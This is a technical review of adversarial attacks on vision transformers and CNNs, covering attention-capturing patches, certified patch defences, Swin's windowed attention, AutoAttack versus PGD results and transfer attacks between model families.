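The exact fooling rate for a CNN depends on its other components. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 with weight standardisation, which rescales the filters, had a fooling rate of 51.3%. Adding group normalisation, which rescales groups of features, raised it to 71.1%.

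### How one key wins the softmax

The attention formula explains how one square can have so much influence. Let $p$ be the repainted token and $s_{ij}$ the scaled score between query $i$ and key $j$. Separating token $p$ from the rest of the sum gives the output for token $i$ as

$$o_i = a_i\,v_p + (1-a_i)\,\bar v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_{ip}}}{e^{s_{ip}} + \sum_{m\neq p} e^{s_{im}}}$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the weighted average of all the other values. The attacker can change $v_p$, which is what the patch contributes, and $s_{ip}$, which determines how much it counts. As $s_{ip}$ grows, $a_i$ approaches 1 and the other tokens' contribution vanishes. If this happens for every $i$, all the tokens receive the same vector, $v_p$.

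In an invented example with five tokens, each value is a single number, positive if it supports the correct class. Four clean tokens have a value of +1 and a score of 0, and the attacked token has a value of −1. If its score is also 0, each token gets a fifth of the weight and the output is +0.6, which still favours the correct class. If the attacker raises its score to 4, its weight rises to 93% and the output falls to −0.86. If the weights were fixed at one fifth, the attacker would need a value below −4 to make the output negative.

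Gu and colleagues' remedy, smoothed attention, divides every score by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T)}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im}/T)}$$

In the invented example, with the attacked token's score still at 4, this has the following effect:

| Temperature | Weight of the attacked token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | −0.86 |
| 2 | 65% | −0.30 |
| 4 | 40% | +0.19 |

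On real images, Gu and colleagues found that smoothing made DeiT harder to fool at several temperatures and rarely reduced clean accuracy. But it doesn't remove the weakness. At a temperature of 2, an attacker can restore the full 93% by raising the score from 4 to 8. Higher temperatures also flatten the differences between clean tokens, which a model may need to separate the object from the background.

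Unlike the example, a real layer adds the attention output to what each token already contains, so a head captured by the patch doesn't immediately erase the information about the image. But the patch can capture many heads, in all twelve layers, and each layer adds the result to the class token.

The example also gives the attacked token the same score for every query. A real ViT has 197 different queries, and it is less obvious that one key could win them all. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain how it can. In trained transformers, the queries of a head often lie close together in one cluster and the keys in another, some distance away. Suppose the attacker moves the patch's key towards the mean query $\bar q$ by adding $c\,\bar q$ to it. Its score with query $i$ then changes by

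$$\Delta s_{ip} = \frac{c\; q_i\cdot \bar q}{\sqrt d}$$

If the queries all point in roughly the same direction, this is large and positive for every $i$, so a single move draws the attention of every query in the head. With queries pointing in many different directions, $\bar q$ would be close to zero and no single move would work for all of them.

In simulations with random inputs, Lovisotto and colleagues found that capture took a smaller change when the vectors had more dimensions, when their average was farther from zero, and when the matrices producing queries and keys had larger weights. Training makes these weights much larger. The largest singular value of the combined matrices, which is the most they can stretch a vector, rose from about 0.8 before training to 61 in ViT-B's first layer and 175 in DeiT-B's. But large weights can't fully explain vulnerability to patches, because DeiT-B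 had higher values than ViT-B in all six layers measured and still withstood patches better.

### Is attention really the cause?

The most direct check uses MLP-Mixer, a network that cuts the image into squares as ViT does but combines them with weights that stay fixed after training. Gu and colleagues measured a fooling rate of 31.4% for Mixer-base, about the same as ResNet50's 30.6%, so cutting an image into squares isn't enough to make a network this vulnerable. Swin, which restricts attention to windows, also did about as well as the CNNs. The Mixer comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Mixer-base is larger than DeiT-small and size alone may help against patches.

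The effect of the patch's position also fits the explanation. DeiT was about equally easy to fool wherever the patch was, while the ResNets were most vulnerable near the centre. ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle, so Gu and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet with images whose subject was in a corner, and the centre was still the most vulnerable position. A central pixel of a CNN can influence more of the later features than a corner pixel can, whereas in DeiT every square can influence every other in the first layer.

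Moving a finished patch gives weaker support. Patches made for DeiT-small fooled it on 61.5% of images when left in place, but on less than 0.3% after a shift of one pixel, because the linear embedding then multiplies each colour by the wrong weight. After a shift of 16 pixels, which places the patch exactly on the neighbouring square, the rate was 8.4%. Gu and colleagues call such patches "highly effective", but that description fits DeiT-tiny better, where the rate was 29.2% after the same shift. After a shift of 32 pixels, the rates fell to 4.3% for DeiT-small and 18.2% for DeiT-tiny. A patch that lands on another square produces the same linear embedding but gets a different position embedding and has different neighbours.

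An attacker can also optimise the adversarial patch without aligning it to the grid, so that it usually overlaps several input patches without fully covering any of them. This lowered DeiT-small's fooling rate from 61.5% to 47.9%, still well above ResNet50's. Exact alignment therefore accounts for less than half of the 31-point gap between the two networks.

Gradient maps show how strongly the model's decision depends on the patch. The repainted square makes up 0.5% of the image, but on average it contained 2.0% of the total gradient for DeiT-small and 0.4% for ResNet50. The largest gradient value fell inside the square in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.2% for ResNet50. These figures support the idea that the patch attracts attention, but they also suggest that complete capture, with a weight close to 1 everywhere, is a simplification, because the pixel with the strongest gradient was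 usually outside the square.

The same formula can explain why DeiT coped better with natural damage. Blur or noise doesn't steer a key towards the queries, so a damaged token can get a low score and little weight. Gu and colleagues' attention maps show this, while ResNet's feature maps look almost the same with and without the damage. This evidence is visual. However, Wang and colleagues' redesigned CNNs matched DeiT-S on other kinds of unusual images without any attention.

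### Attacks that target the scores

Ordinary gradient attacks may miss much of this weakness. The slope of a softmax weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$. At a weight of one half the slope is 0.25, but at 1/197, each token's weight in ViT when attention is uniform, it is only about 0.005. So when a patch starts with little weight, the gradient for increasing that weight is very small. A token affects the attention output through both its weights and its values, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the weights was typically about twenty times smaller. PGD therefore mainly optimizes the values the patch contributes, almost as if the weights were constant.

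Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term that rewards high scores directly, before the softmax. For one head with $n$ queries it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{kq} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \frac{q_j\cdot k_p}{\sqrt d}$$

They combine the heads and layers with a smooth version of the maximum, so that the attack concentrates on the heads it can capture. A variant uses only the class token's query. The tests repainted a square of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner of 1,000 images, using 250 steps of PGD with or without momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the class-token variant in the last row:

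| Attack | ResNet50 | ViT-B | ViT-B, 384 pixels | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 82.0 |
| PGD | 55.1 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 36.0 |
| PGD with momentum | 49.0 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| The same, plus attention term | – | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 13.1 |

Momentum alone lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 3.1%, and adding the attention term removed most of the remaining accuracy. The term made the biggest difference for ViT-B at 384 by 384 pixels, where the square covers only 0.17% of the image.

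The comparison with ResNet50 is less fair than Gu and colleagues' because the models are public checkpoints that were trained differently, and because the patch is in a corner, where a CNN is least sensitive, as Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge. Training also matters among the transformers. DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B, but it kept 13.1% accuracy while ViT-B kept almost none.

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also attack attention, but they reward a high weight after the softmax. They choose the input patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, then optimise its pixels. For ResNets, which have no attention weights, they choose the patch with the largest average gradient. On 2,500 images, one optimised patch left DeiT-S with 6.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 24.0%. The two largest networks were nearly equal after one patch, at 22.1% for DeiT-B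 and 22.6% for ResNet-152. Optimising a second patch reduced their accuracy to 1.3% and 7.4%.

These figures come from the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the ranking doesn't depend on the attention reward. Adding the reward directly made the attack on DeiT-B much weaker, leaving 63.5% accuracy, because the two goals often required opposite pixel changes. After Fu and colleagues corrected for these conflicts, the reward lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 22.1% to 19.0%. Adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 4/255 gave only partial protection, raising accuracy under a one-patch attack from 4.0% to 22.5% for DeiT-Ti and from 12.7% to 23.5% for ResNet-18.

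### When the ranking reverses

Fu and colleagues then weakened the attack in two ways. They limited how far each colour could change, or kept the number of altered pixels fixed and spread them over the image. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One input patch, by up to 8/255 | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| One input patch, by up to 128/255 | 14.5 | 24.6 |
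| One input patch, without limit | 6.3 | 24.0 |
| 0.05% of all pixels, within one patch | 69.0 | 57.0 |
| 0.5% of all pixels, within one patch | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| 0.5% of all pixels, anywhere | 3.6 | 0.2 |

DeiT-S did worse than ResNet-50 only when the changes were strong and concentrated. The last two rows each allow about 250 changed pixels, but which model does worse depends on whether those pixels fill one token or are spread across many. This makes sense if the attacker needs to control most of a token's pixels to align its key with the queries.

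At 8/255, however, Gu and colleagues found the CNN slightly more robust, with fooling rates of 4.1% for DeiT-small and 2.9% for ResNet50. Fu and colleagues' accuracies correspond to fooling rates of roughly 16% for DeiT-S and 33% for ResNet-50. But Fu and colleagues used a public ResNet-50 trained without DeiT's augmentation, and they placed each patch where the network was most sensitive. Compared with random placement, this lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.6 points and DeiT-S's by only 1.2. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so the public models' results don't establish that attention protects against weak patches.

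DeiT-S resisted the texture patch attack much better than ResNet-50 until both were trained with CutMix. This result seems to differ from those above because the texture attack takes its patches from a ready-made dictionary of textures, whereas those attacks optimise every pixel for the model and the image. A texture from a dictionary is unlikely to produce a key near the centre of the queries, so it acts more like natural damage or an object in the way. Resistance to these depends heavily on augmentation, which explains why CutMix closed the gap.

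Lovisotto and colleagues also ran Patch-RS, which finds the pixels by random search. It left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy and ResNet50 with 70.8%. ViT-B was also the less accurate of the two under the gradient attacks, so the lack of gradients doesn't explain the difference by itself. Patch-RS still fell far short of exposing ViT-B's full weakness.

### Object detectors

Capturing attention can do more damage in a detector, because one image contains many objects to miss. DETR, a detector from 2020, processes the image with a CNN and passes the resulting features to a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues put a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image near the top left corner and excluded detections that mostly overlapped it. They scored the rest by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurately a detector identifies and locates objects. On 100 images,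 the mAP of a DETR with a ResNet101 fell from 54.4 to 31.8 under an ordinary attack and to 2.1 when the attack also targeted the first attention layer. A loss that used only the attention scores, not the detector's output, had the same effect. The version with a ResNet50 was harder to disrupt, and its mAP fell from 53.0 to 21.0 under the combined attack.

Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each query reads a few sampled points instead of every token. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) note in *Corrupting Attention* that no single key serves all the queries in this design, so one token controlled by an attacker can't dominate attention. They describe a 2025 attack by Alam and colleagues that overcomes this limit with two patches. The first redirects the sampling points of nearby tokens to the second, which carries the harmful pattern.

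Jayasundara and colleagues' own attack changes every pixel by up to 8/255 instead of adding a patch. It pushes the attention scores of tokens on detected objects towards a chosen target. When the target was equal scores, DETR's mAP on 5,000 images fell from 42.1 to 0.97, while random noise of the same size lowered it to 39.9. Reversing or shuffling the scores was nearly as effective. Reversing them lowered the mAP of a large detector with deformable attention from 56.8 to 1.4. Attacking the scores before the softmax was again more effective than attacking the weights after it, which lowered DETR's mAP to 8.0.

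A patch that monopolises attention is therefore only one way to exploit attention. Equal scores have the same effect as an extremely high softmax temperature, so DETR's collapse suggests that smoothing attention can go too far. But the attack also changes the CNN's features, so the attention weights may not explain all of the damage.

### From a single square to a printed patch

A patch that fails when it moves by one pixel is no use as a sticker. The 61.5% fooling rate also required optimising a separate patch for each image. When Gu and colleagues pasted patches made for one image into others, they fooled DeiT-small only 2.1% of the time. Patches of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, fooled it 13.4% of the time, compared with 8.1% for ResNet50. The single-square attack is useful for studying attention, but an attack in front of a real camera needs a larger patch, optimised over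 many images and positions.

Such patches do work on transformers. In Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues' *STRAP-ViT* (2026), patches of 40 by 40 pixels, about 3% of the image, reduced a ViT-Base model's ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to between 3.6% and 31.9%, depending on the method used to make them. The paper includes no CNN for comparison, so these figures can't show whether attention makes a printed patch more dangerous. The experiments also took place entirely in software, without the changes in lighting and viewing angle that affect a printed patch.

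An attack on an object detector can target several attention layers at once. Jayasundara and colleagues describe a 2026 method that places a patch on the object and disrupts attention in both the encoder and the decoder, which uses the encoder's output to produce detections.

### Certified defence by leaving tokens out

Attention lets one patch affect every token, but it also makes it easy to run a transformer on part of an image. A ViT accepts any number of tokens, and because each carries a position embedding, the remaining tokens keep their positions when others are removed. A standard CNN needs a complete grid, so it has to process blanked-out pixels where the image is missing.

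Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, used this to speed up an existing defence called derandomized smoothing. It classifies many copies of an image, each blank except for one vertical strip, and the copies vote. With strips 19 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image gives 224 copies, one for each starting column. An adversarial patch $m$ pixels wide can touch at most $\Delta = m + b - 1$ strips of width $b$. In the worst case, each of these takes a vote from the winning class and gives it to the runner-up. The result is therefore certain to survive if

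$$n_c > \max_{c'\neq c} n_{c'} + 2\Delta$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winner. For a patch 32 pixels wide, Δ is 50 and the winner has to lead by more than 100 votes. The guarantee covers every possible content and position of the patch, including one that captures all the attention in the strips it touches, because those votes already count as lost.

A strip 19 pixels wide touches two or three of the 14 columns of input patches. The ViT can drop the rest and process 28 or 42 image tokens instead of 196, which barely changes its accuracy on the strips. These are the results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image:

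| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 61.4 | 28.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 |

The time saving comes from the architecture. The higher certified accuracy may come partly from training, because the ViTs started from DeiT checkpoints and the ResNets from standard ones. DeiT's recipe includes random erasing and CutMix, which could help a network recognise an object from a small part of it. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of network on strips, but for only 30 epochs.

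Huang, Ma and Li's *PatchCensor* (2023) gives a different guarantee. The method hides one small region of the image at a time by blocking attention to that region's tokens, which requires no retraining. Keeping the rest of the image preserves far more information than keeping only a strip. Wherever the adversarial patch is, at least one run hides it completely. The method accepts the image if all the runs agree with the ordinary prediction, and otherwise raises an alarm.

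The proof starts with a clean image for which every run predicts the same class. After an attack, the run that hides the patch has the same visible tokens as before, so it still predicts that class. The attacked image can then pass the check only if its ordinary prediction is also that class. An attacker can still trigger an alarm but can't get a wrong answer accepted.

With the usual 16-pixel squares, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch three squares in each direction, so the hidden region has to be three squares by three. On a 14 by 14 grid it has 12 × 12 = 144 possible positions, and the model needs one run for each, plus the ordinary run. PatchCensor saves training, but checking an image still takes many runs, each on nearly the whole image. Huang and colleagues report certified accuracy on ImageNet as 67.1% in their abstract and 69.4% in their results, with 81.8% clean accuracy. A ResNet50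 fine-tuned on images with hidden regions, using the same positions, reached 56.3% certified and 75.5% clean accuracy. PatchCensor's certified figures are higher than Salman and colleagues' partly because its task is easier. It only has to detect a possible attack, while the vote over strips has to give the right class despite the attack.

A certified defence can mask the image itself instead of the tokens. The 2022 defence PatchCleanser does this in two rounds and works with any classifier. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list its robust accuracy with a ViT as 62.1% against a 32-by-32-pixel patch, well above the smoothed ViT-B's 38.3%.

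### Altering suspicious tokens

STRAP-ViT gives up the guarantee in return for a single run. It looks for tokens with unusual contents before they enter the first attention layer. A softmax turns the entries of token $t$ into a distribution $p_t$, and the defence compares this with the average distribution $q_t$ for the same position in clean images:

$$s_t = \sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{p_t+q_t}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p_t) - \tfrac12 H(q_t)}$$

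Here $H$ is the entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more evenly spread. The score is zero if the two distributions are identical. The defence applies a random combination of transformations to the highest-scoring tokens, usually two to eight of them, to shrink or flatten their contents. An attacker's key then no longer has the direction and length it needs to get the largest softmax weight.

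Against a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, this raised the ViT-Base model's accuracy from 3.6% to 78.8% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 0.4 points. Chattopadhyay and colleagues aim to alter enough tokens to cover at least half of the patch. Here that takes at least four tokens of 256 pixels each, so the lowest setting, two tokens, would be too few.

They also tried an attack designed against the defence, which keeps the patch's anomaly score within the clean image's range and accounts for all the transformations during optimisation. It lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline. Salman and colleagues note that stronger adaptive attacks broke several earlier patch defences that had no certificate. A tougher test would combine the limit on the anomaly score with Lovisotto and colleagues' attention term, since a patch with an ordinary anomaly score could still have a key close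 to the queries.

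## Swin: what local and shifted windows change

An adversarial patch does so much damage to ViT because every token can attend to it from the first layer onwards. In Swin, most tokens can't attend to the patch in the first layer. Gu and colleagues trained Swin under the same settings as the other networks in their comparison and found it about as hard to fool as CNNs by repainting one 16 by 16 pixel square. Smoothing the attention helped DeiT but made almost no difference to Swin, as one would expect if the patch wasn't capturing much of Swin's attention.

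Swin resists adversarial patches but is weak against small changes to every pixel. When Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack at radius 0.001, Swin-S kept 7.9% accuracy and ViT-S/16 kept 48.1%, although the two models are almost the same size (50 and 49 million parameters). Gu and colleagues attribute the resistance to Swin's windows, and Shao and colleagues attribute the weakness to the same windows, but neither group varied the windows while holding everything else fixed.

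### One repainted square, stage by stage

A square of 16 by 16 pixels is a single token in ViT. In Swin's first stage it is 16 tokens, because each token there covers only 4 by 4 pixels. The first layer's windows are 28 pixels wide, so the square falls into one, two or four of the 64 windows, depending on its position. Suppose its top left corner is 112 pixels from the top and left edges, at the centre of the image. It then lies within one window, and its influence can spread as follows:

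| Stage | Tokens the square fills | Area affected after the first layer | Area affected after the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 28 × 28 pixels | 56 × 56 pixels |
| 2 | 4 | 112 × 112 pixels | 168 × 168 pixels |
| 3 | 1 | Whole image | Whole image |
| 4 | A quarter of one | Whole image | Whole image |

Let $W(i)$ be the set of tokens that share a window with token $i$, $s_{ij}$ the scaled score and $B_{ij}$ Swin's position bias. The attention weights are then

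$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + B_{ij})}{\sum_{m \in W(i)} \exp(s_{im} + B_{im})} \;\text{ if } j \in W(i), \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

The second case limits the attacker, because a token gives no weight to a key in another window, however high that key's score would be. In Swin's first layer, the square can affect 49 of the 3,136 tokens, while in ViT's it can affect every token.

In the second layer, the shifted window borders cut through the square, putting nine of its tokens in one window, three in each of two others and one in a fourth. Each group now shares a window with tokens from beyond the old border, so the affected area grows to 56 by 56 pixels. Merging then makes every window cover more of the image, and the square affects the whole grid by the fifth layer, or by the seventh if the square is in a corner of the image.

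This influence is indirect, however, because other tokens mix it with clean content before passing it on. In Swin, any two positions can attend to each other directly only in stage 4, the last two layers, whereas in ViT they can do so in every layer. Swin-S has 18 layers in stage 3, compared with six in Swin-T, so the square's influence can spread through more layers before attention becomes global.

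The square is in a stronger position inside its own window than in ViT. It holds 16 of the window's 49 tokens, so it would receive about a third of the attention weight even if every score were equal, compared with 0.5% in ViT. The windows limit how far a captured head can spread the patch's content in the early layers, but they don't make the head harder to capture.

Two other parts of Swin might make its queries harder to capture. Liu and colleagues gave each query 32 entries, half as many as in ViT-Base, and in Lovisotto and colleagues' simulations, capture required a larger change when the vectors were shorter. Swin also averages its 49 final tokens instead of reading a class token, so an attacker can't succeed by capturing one query.

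Swin's windows offer no protection against a change to every pixel. Such a change alters all 3,136 tokens at the start, including all 49 in each of the 64 windows, so it doesn't need to spread from one window to another. This doesn't explain why Swin does worse than ViT, which has no windows to protect it either.

### How much PGD misses

The AutoAttack result for Swin-S is striking partly because PGD had suggested something much milder. These are Shao and colleagues' accuracies at radius 0.001, in per cent, with the difference between the two attacks in points:

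| Model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 78.8 | 33.5 | 6.8 | 26.7 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 32.1 |
| Swin-B | 82.3 | 38.8 | 2.4 | 36.4 |
| Swin-L | 84.2 | 38.7 | 4.3 | 34.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 7.3 |
| DeiT-B | 81.3 | 46.6 | 20.4 | 26.2 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 47.7 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 26.5 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 15.0 |

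About four in five of the images that Swin-S still classified correctly after PGD had an adversarial example that PGD failed to find. Swin-S is 12 points ahead of the ResNet under PGD but 5 points behind it under AutoAttack, so a study that ran only PGD would have concluded that Swin is more robust than an ordinary CNN. Kim and colleagues' pixel attack also follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, so it too may have made Swin-B look more robust than it is.

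The windows alone are unlikely to be the cause, because PGD also overstated robustness by 26 points for DeiT-B, which attends globally, and ConvNeXt-S, which has no attention. The abrupt turns that Kim and colleagues found in Swin-B's internal features can't fully explain the error either. They found the same turns in ViT-B, where accuracy under PGD was only about 9 points higher than under AutoAttack. The training recipe that Swin and DeiT mostly share could also contribute, but the distilled DeiT models share it too and had much smaller differences.

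PGD's failures also cast some doubt on Swin's resistance to a single adversarial patch, because Gu and colleagues' patch attack uses the same kind of gradient and has no term that targets attention scores. But it runs for 10,000 steps, compared with 40 for Shao and colleagues' PGD, so it may be much more thorough. Lovisotto and colleagues' attention attack, with its loss adapted to Swin's windows, would be a better test.

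### A second set of AutoAttack results

Fu and colleagues also attacked public Swin models at radius 0.001, and their results are hard to reconcile with Shao and colleagues'. Swin-S kept 47.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 43.3% under AutoAttack, a difference of only 4 points. These are their AutoAttack results for models of roughly equal computational cost, in per cent:

| Cost | Swin | DeiT, no teacher | ResNet |
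|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 35.8 (Swin-T) | 51.9 (DeiT-S) | 25.4 (ResNet-50) |
| Higher | 44.6 (Swin-B) | 51.1 (DeiT-B) | 39.6 (ResNet-152) |

Both studies put Swin below DeiT. They disagree about whether it is above or below ResNet.

The 35-point disagreement over Swin-S is too large to be sampling error, since Fu and colleagues used 2,500 images and Shao and colleagues used 1,000. The models or the image preparation may have differed. Shao and colleagues' Swin-T reached 78.8% on clean images, while Fu and colleagues' reached 81.0%, close to the 81.3% reported by Liu and colleagues. If both groups had tested the same network at the same effective radius, the lower Swin-S score would be closer to the truth. It isn't clear that they did, so how Swin compares with ordinary CNNs remains unsettled.

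Fu and colleagues conclude that global attention itself makes a model more robust to conventional attacks. Their models had been trained differently, but Tang and colleagues aligned the training of all the architectures in RobustART and got a similar ranking. Their five most robust models under AutoAttack included DeiT-B and two ViTs but no Swin. Swin-B was not simply poorly trained, since it ranked fifth on clean images and first on a set of naturally difficult photographs. Differences in training therefore don't seem enough to explain Swin's lower robustness. But the most robust model under AutoAttack was ViTAE-S, a transformer with built-in convolutions, which suggests that a model can use local processing without being fragile.

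### A patch that works anywhere

Gu and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each image and fixed its position. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023; not the Shao cited for the AutoAttack tests) made patches that work on many images and in any position. A small convolutional network turns random noise into a patch, the program pastes it at a random place on a training image, and the model under attack classifies the result. Training adjusts only the patch-making network, to raise the probability of a chosen wrong class.

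The attack counts as successful only if the model picks that exact class, and the count includes only images that the model classified correctly without the patch. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Width of the square patch | Share of the image | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 59.5 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 96.8 | 69.6 | 64.3 |
| 80 pixels | 12.8% | 99.6 | 97.1 | 88.7 |

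At the smallest size, the patch fooled Swin-B almost nine times as often as ViT-B/16. At the largest size, it fooled both models on nearly every image, so their results were almost equal. Shao tested no CNN, so these results don't directly conflict with the finding that Swin resists a single square about as well as CNNs. But they show that windows don't generally make a transformer safer against patches than global attention does.

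Size is part of the explanation, since even the smallest of these patches has nine times the area of Gu and colleagues' square. A 48-pixel patch fills at least one of Swin's first-stage windows in about half of its possible positions, and a 64-pixel patch always does. The attacker then controls all 49 tokens in that window, so none of the attention there goes to clean tokens. Such a patch also extends into neighbouring windows, so it depends less on the shifts to spread its influence.

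Movement may matter even more. A patch that can appear anywhere in the image can have 256 different offsets from ViT's grid of 16-pixel squares, and each offset pairs the patch's colours with different weights in the linear embedding. Swin's 4-pixel grid has only 16 offsets, and its position bias depends on the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. A single pattern should therefore produce similar tokens in many more positions in Swin than in ViT, although Swin's windows and merging layers have their own grids. Shao didn't test this explanation and instead attributes Swin-B's weakness to its reliance on low-level features, citing Shao and colleagues.

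The patches tolerated some distortion. Shifting their colours changed the success rate by less than one point on both ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. Shao also reports that printed patches still fooled the models when placed beside objects and photographed with a phone.

### Are the windows responsible?

Besides using windows, Swin differs from ViT in that it starts with smaller input patches, merges tokens between stages, uses a relative position bias, has shorter queries and averages its final tokens. Its training recipe also differs slightly from DeiT's. Liu and colleagues left out repeated augmentation and skipped layers at random more often, at rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for Swin-T, Swin-S and Swin-B, compared with 0.1 for DeiT.

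Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, tested several of these differences by changing one part of DeiT-Ti at a time. They attacked the resulting models with single-step FGSM. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean | Under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 22.3 |
| Attention limited to local windows | 69.1 | 21.0 |
| Learned relative positions | 71.8 | 22.3 |
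| Average of the tokens instead of a class token | 72.4 | 28.4 |
| 2, 8 and 2 layers on grids of 28, 14 and 7 tokens | 76.4 | 22.3 |
| 2, 2, 6 and 2 layers on grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 tokens | 76.4 | 17.5 |

Local windows lowered accuracy under attack by 1.3 points. Mao and colleagues suggest this is partly because they disrupt the connections between distant parts of the image. But the windows also lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points, so accuracy under attack as a share of clean accuracy barely changed, from 30.9% to 30.4%.

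The fine token grid had a larger effect. The last two models in the table have the same clean accuracy, but the one that starts with 56 by 56 tokens did 4.8 points worse under attack. That model has the same grids and number of layers per stage as Swin-T, but no windows. On this evidence, Swin's small input patches are a more likely cause of its weakness than its windows. Relative positions made no difference and averaging the tokens helped, so neither is likely to be the cause.

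These results all come from FGSM, and FGSM results can be wrong even about the direction of an effect. Mao and colleagues found that the token-merging module from T2T-ViT raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy under attack from 22.3% to 25.4%. Shao and colleagues also found that this module helped against a single-step attack. Under AutoAttack, however, their T2T-ViT-14 had only 12.9% accuracy, while DeiT-S, which is the same size and also had no extra pre-training data, had 30.2%. Windows could likewise reduce accuracy under a strong attack by much more than the 1.3 points measured with FGSM.

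*PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting abnormal images, argues that self-attention is easier to attack when each token attends to only a few others. In its experiment on brain scans, a ViT-Base was less vulnerable on images where its last layer spread attention more widely, with or without adversarial training. Swin's windows let each token attend to at most 49 tokens, so by this argument Swin should be easier to attack. But the experiment didn't compare architectures, and the cap doesn't determine how attention is spread. For example, a Swin token can divide its attention evenly among all 49 tokens in its window while a ViT token puts nearly all of its attention on three.

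No published test, including from 2025 and 2026, appears to change only the windows and then apply AutoAttack or a strong patch attack. Liu and colleagues already trained a suitable pair of Swin-T models, which reached 81.3% accuracy on clean images with shifted windows and 80.2% with fixed windows. Attacking both would isolate the effect of shifting. Isolating the effect of local attention would also require a Swin with global attention in every stage, which would take a lot of compute because stage 1 has 3,136 tokens. For now, it is a conjecture that the windows explain both Swin's resistance to a single square and its weakness to changes across the whole image.

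## Attacks built on one kind of model and used on another

Most of the comparisons so far gave the attacker full access to the model. With that access and a large enough radius, the architecture makes no difference. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked three ViTs and four CNNs on ImageNet at radius 0.062, or about 16 brightness steps. This is far larger than the radii at which public ViTs had a lead. PGD reduced all seven models to 0% accuracy.

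In transfer attacks, adversarial images computed on BiT-M-R50x1, a CNN, fooled ViT-L/16 only 11.8% of the time, while images computed on ViT-L/16 fooled the CNN 34.3% of the time. BiT (Big Transfer) is a family of large CNNs pre-trained on the same 14 million images as ViT-L/16, so pre-training data can't explain the difference.

### Reading the transfer matrix

Mahmood and colleagues define the transferability from a source model $C_i$ to a target model $C_j$ as

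$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\,C_j(A_{C_i}(x_k, y_k)) \ne y_k\,\big]$$

Here $A_{C_i}(x_k, y_k)$ is the adversarial image computed on the source, and the bracket equals 1 if the target misclassifies it and 0 otherwise. Each pair uses $m = 1{,}000$ images that both models classify correctly, so $t_{i,j}$ is a fooling rate.

For each pair of models, the researchers ran FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum, and kept the highest transfer rate. From ViT-L/16 to ResNet-50, PGD transferred 19.6% of the time, FGSM 42.4% and PGD with momentum 43.7%. Plain PGD fools the source model every time, but it fits the perturbation so closely to that model that much of it doesn't work on other models.

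Averaging the ImageNet results by family, and leaving out attacks on the source itself, gives these fooling rates in per cent:

| Attack computed on | Used on ViTs | Used on BiTs | Used on ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTs | 59 | 33 | 37 |
| BiTs | 10 | 26 | 18 |
| ResNets | 24 | 40 | 88 |

Attacks from either kind of CNN rarely fooled ViTs, while attacks from ViTs fooled CNNs more often. But the table shows differences among CNNs as well as between CNNs and ViTs. Attacks from one BiT model fooled the other only 26% of the time and the ResNets 18%, so BiT is a poor source for attacks on CNNs too. Attacks from ResNets fooled ViTs more than twice as often as attacks from BiT did, so the 11.8% figure is unusually low for transfer from a CNN.

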